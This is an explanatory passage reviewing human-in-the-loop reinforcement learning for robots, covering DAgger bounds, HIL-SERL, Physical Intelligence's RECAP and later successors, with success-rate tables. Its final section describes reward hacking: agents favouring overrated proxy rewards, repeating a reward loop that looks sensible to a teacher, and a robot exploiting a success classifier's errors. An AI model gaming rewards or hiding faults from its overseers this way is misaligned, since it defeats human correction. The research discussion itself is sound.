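The two shortfalls are those of the teacher's own policy and the policy the teacher judges by. The threshold δ is how much worse an action must be before the teacher steps in, and ε is a rate of disagreement with these policies. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the teacher would get 40, and the policy the teacher judges by would get 90, so the shortfalls are 60 and 10. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10 + 5 = 15. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only the teacher's own shortfall, so it is 60 + 5 = 65.

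Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100 per cent success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. So at least one operator's timing was good enough for these two tasks.

### Robots that learn from both

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a later system from the same laboratory that adds a reward for finishing the task. The researchers first train a classifier to recognize success in camera images, typically from 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples that take about five minutes to collect. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements. Training starts with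 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person takes over when the robot gets stuck or makes a mistake. The robot learns from these corrections by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

For comparison, they trained HG-DAgger policies with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. On three tasks, including the first two in the table, they also tested reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations but no corrections. The table shows success rates in per cent, over 100 attempts per task:

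| Task | Corrections, no reward | Reward, no corrections | Both (HIL-SERL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29 | 48 | 100 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41 | 0 | 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2 | not tested | 100 |
| Clipping a cable | 95 | not tested | 100 |
| Average of ten tasks | 54 | not tested | 100 |

(The paper gives HG-DAgger's average as 49.7 per cent, but that figure includes two tasks for which the comparison was plain cloning.)

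The robot needed both corrections and reward on the dashboard task. It never succeeded without corrections, and it succeeded less than half the time without reward. Corrections weren't necessary for flipping an object in a pan, which is hard to correct as it happens. Reward and demonstrations produced 100 successes in 100 attempts, though that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every time on all three of the tasks tested.

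HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Unlike a label, a discounted reward gives the robot an incentive to act faster than the teacher. If the robot acted ten times a second and γ were 0.99, success would be worth 0.58 after 5.4 seconds but only 0.38 after 9.6.

Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long interventions that finish the task. The agent then overestimates the value of the states before each intervention, because they led to a success it couldn't have achieved alone. AggreVaTe's learner takes the narrow cliff road for a similar reason.

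*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies the combination to a much larger model that controls robots from camera images and written commands. In its method, RECAP, the robots attempt a task, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 30 steps later it predicts 60. The robot is 10 steps ahead of the first prediction, so its actions have a positive advantage. If the second prediction is 90, the robot is 20 steps behind and the advantage is negative.

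RECAP turns these advantages back into labels by labeling an action "good" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the policy is given the label "good" and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. In effect, the labels come from a value function instead of from users, as they did in Judah's work, and a value function can label every step, which a person can't.

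On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These results are for the whole method, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the corrections.

Other researchers have since adopted this method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid robots in shops, because a policy trained only on demonstrations can't improve from its own experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which studies learning across 96 robots, uses a version of RECAP as a baseline and marks a step as good if its advantage is in the top 30 per cent of the dataset. The share of good marks therefore stays the same however well or badly the robots perform, so actions are graded on a curve, somewhat as MacGlashan's trainers graded them.

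*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists two successors to HIL-SERL: ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model away from unsatisfactory motions. The paper criticises such systems for having to learn the whole task by reinforcement learning instead of dividing it into stages. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another successor, shapes the value estimates around the teacher's actions, and tests this on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling deformable objects.

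### Where no label reaches

In all these systems, most states have no label from the teacher. The agent can generalize from labels in similar states, but elsewhere it follows the reward, even when the reward is flawed.

ICoPro's proxy reward for Hero counts every gain in score as 1, although rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature only 50. An agent that can either shoot three creatures or rescue one miner would get a proxy reward of 3 for the creatures, worth 150 points, and 1 for the miner, worth 1,000. A teacher who cares about the real score can correct this choice in a few rooms. In rooms that look different, the agent may still prefer the creatures, and the pseudo-labels will then reinforce that preference.

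A policy trained on labels alone can also be wrong in those rooms, but its training doesn't push it toward any particular mistake. Reward maximization makes the agent more likely to make the mistakes that the reward overrates. It can also lead the agent away from labelled states altogether if the reward is higher in states the teacher has never commented on.

Asking for labels in every round reduces this risk, because the excerpts come from the agent's latest behaviour. Suppose a new fault appears in one excerpt in 100 and the teacher sees 20 excerpts per round. The teacher then has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the fault in one round and an 87 per cent chance over ten rounds. But the teacher must also recognize it within 25 steps. If an agent repeats a 60-step loop to keep collecting the same reward, every excerpt may look like sensible play.

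The other designs can also miss mistakes. HIL-SERL's classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate, but a robot can learn to return to a position that the classifier mistakes for success. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples to fix such errors. An RLIF agent receives no penalty for a mistake that the teacher can't see. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work how the errors in the reward and in the corrections must differ to guarantee that combining the two helps.
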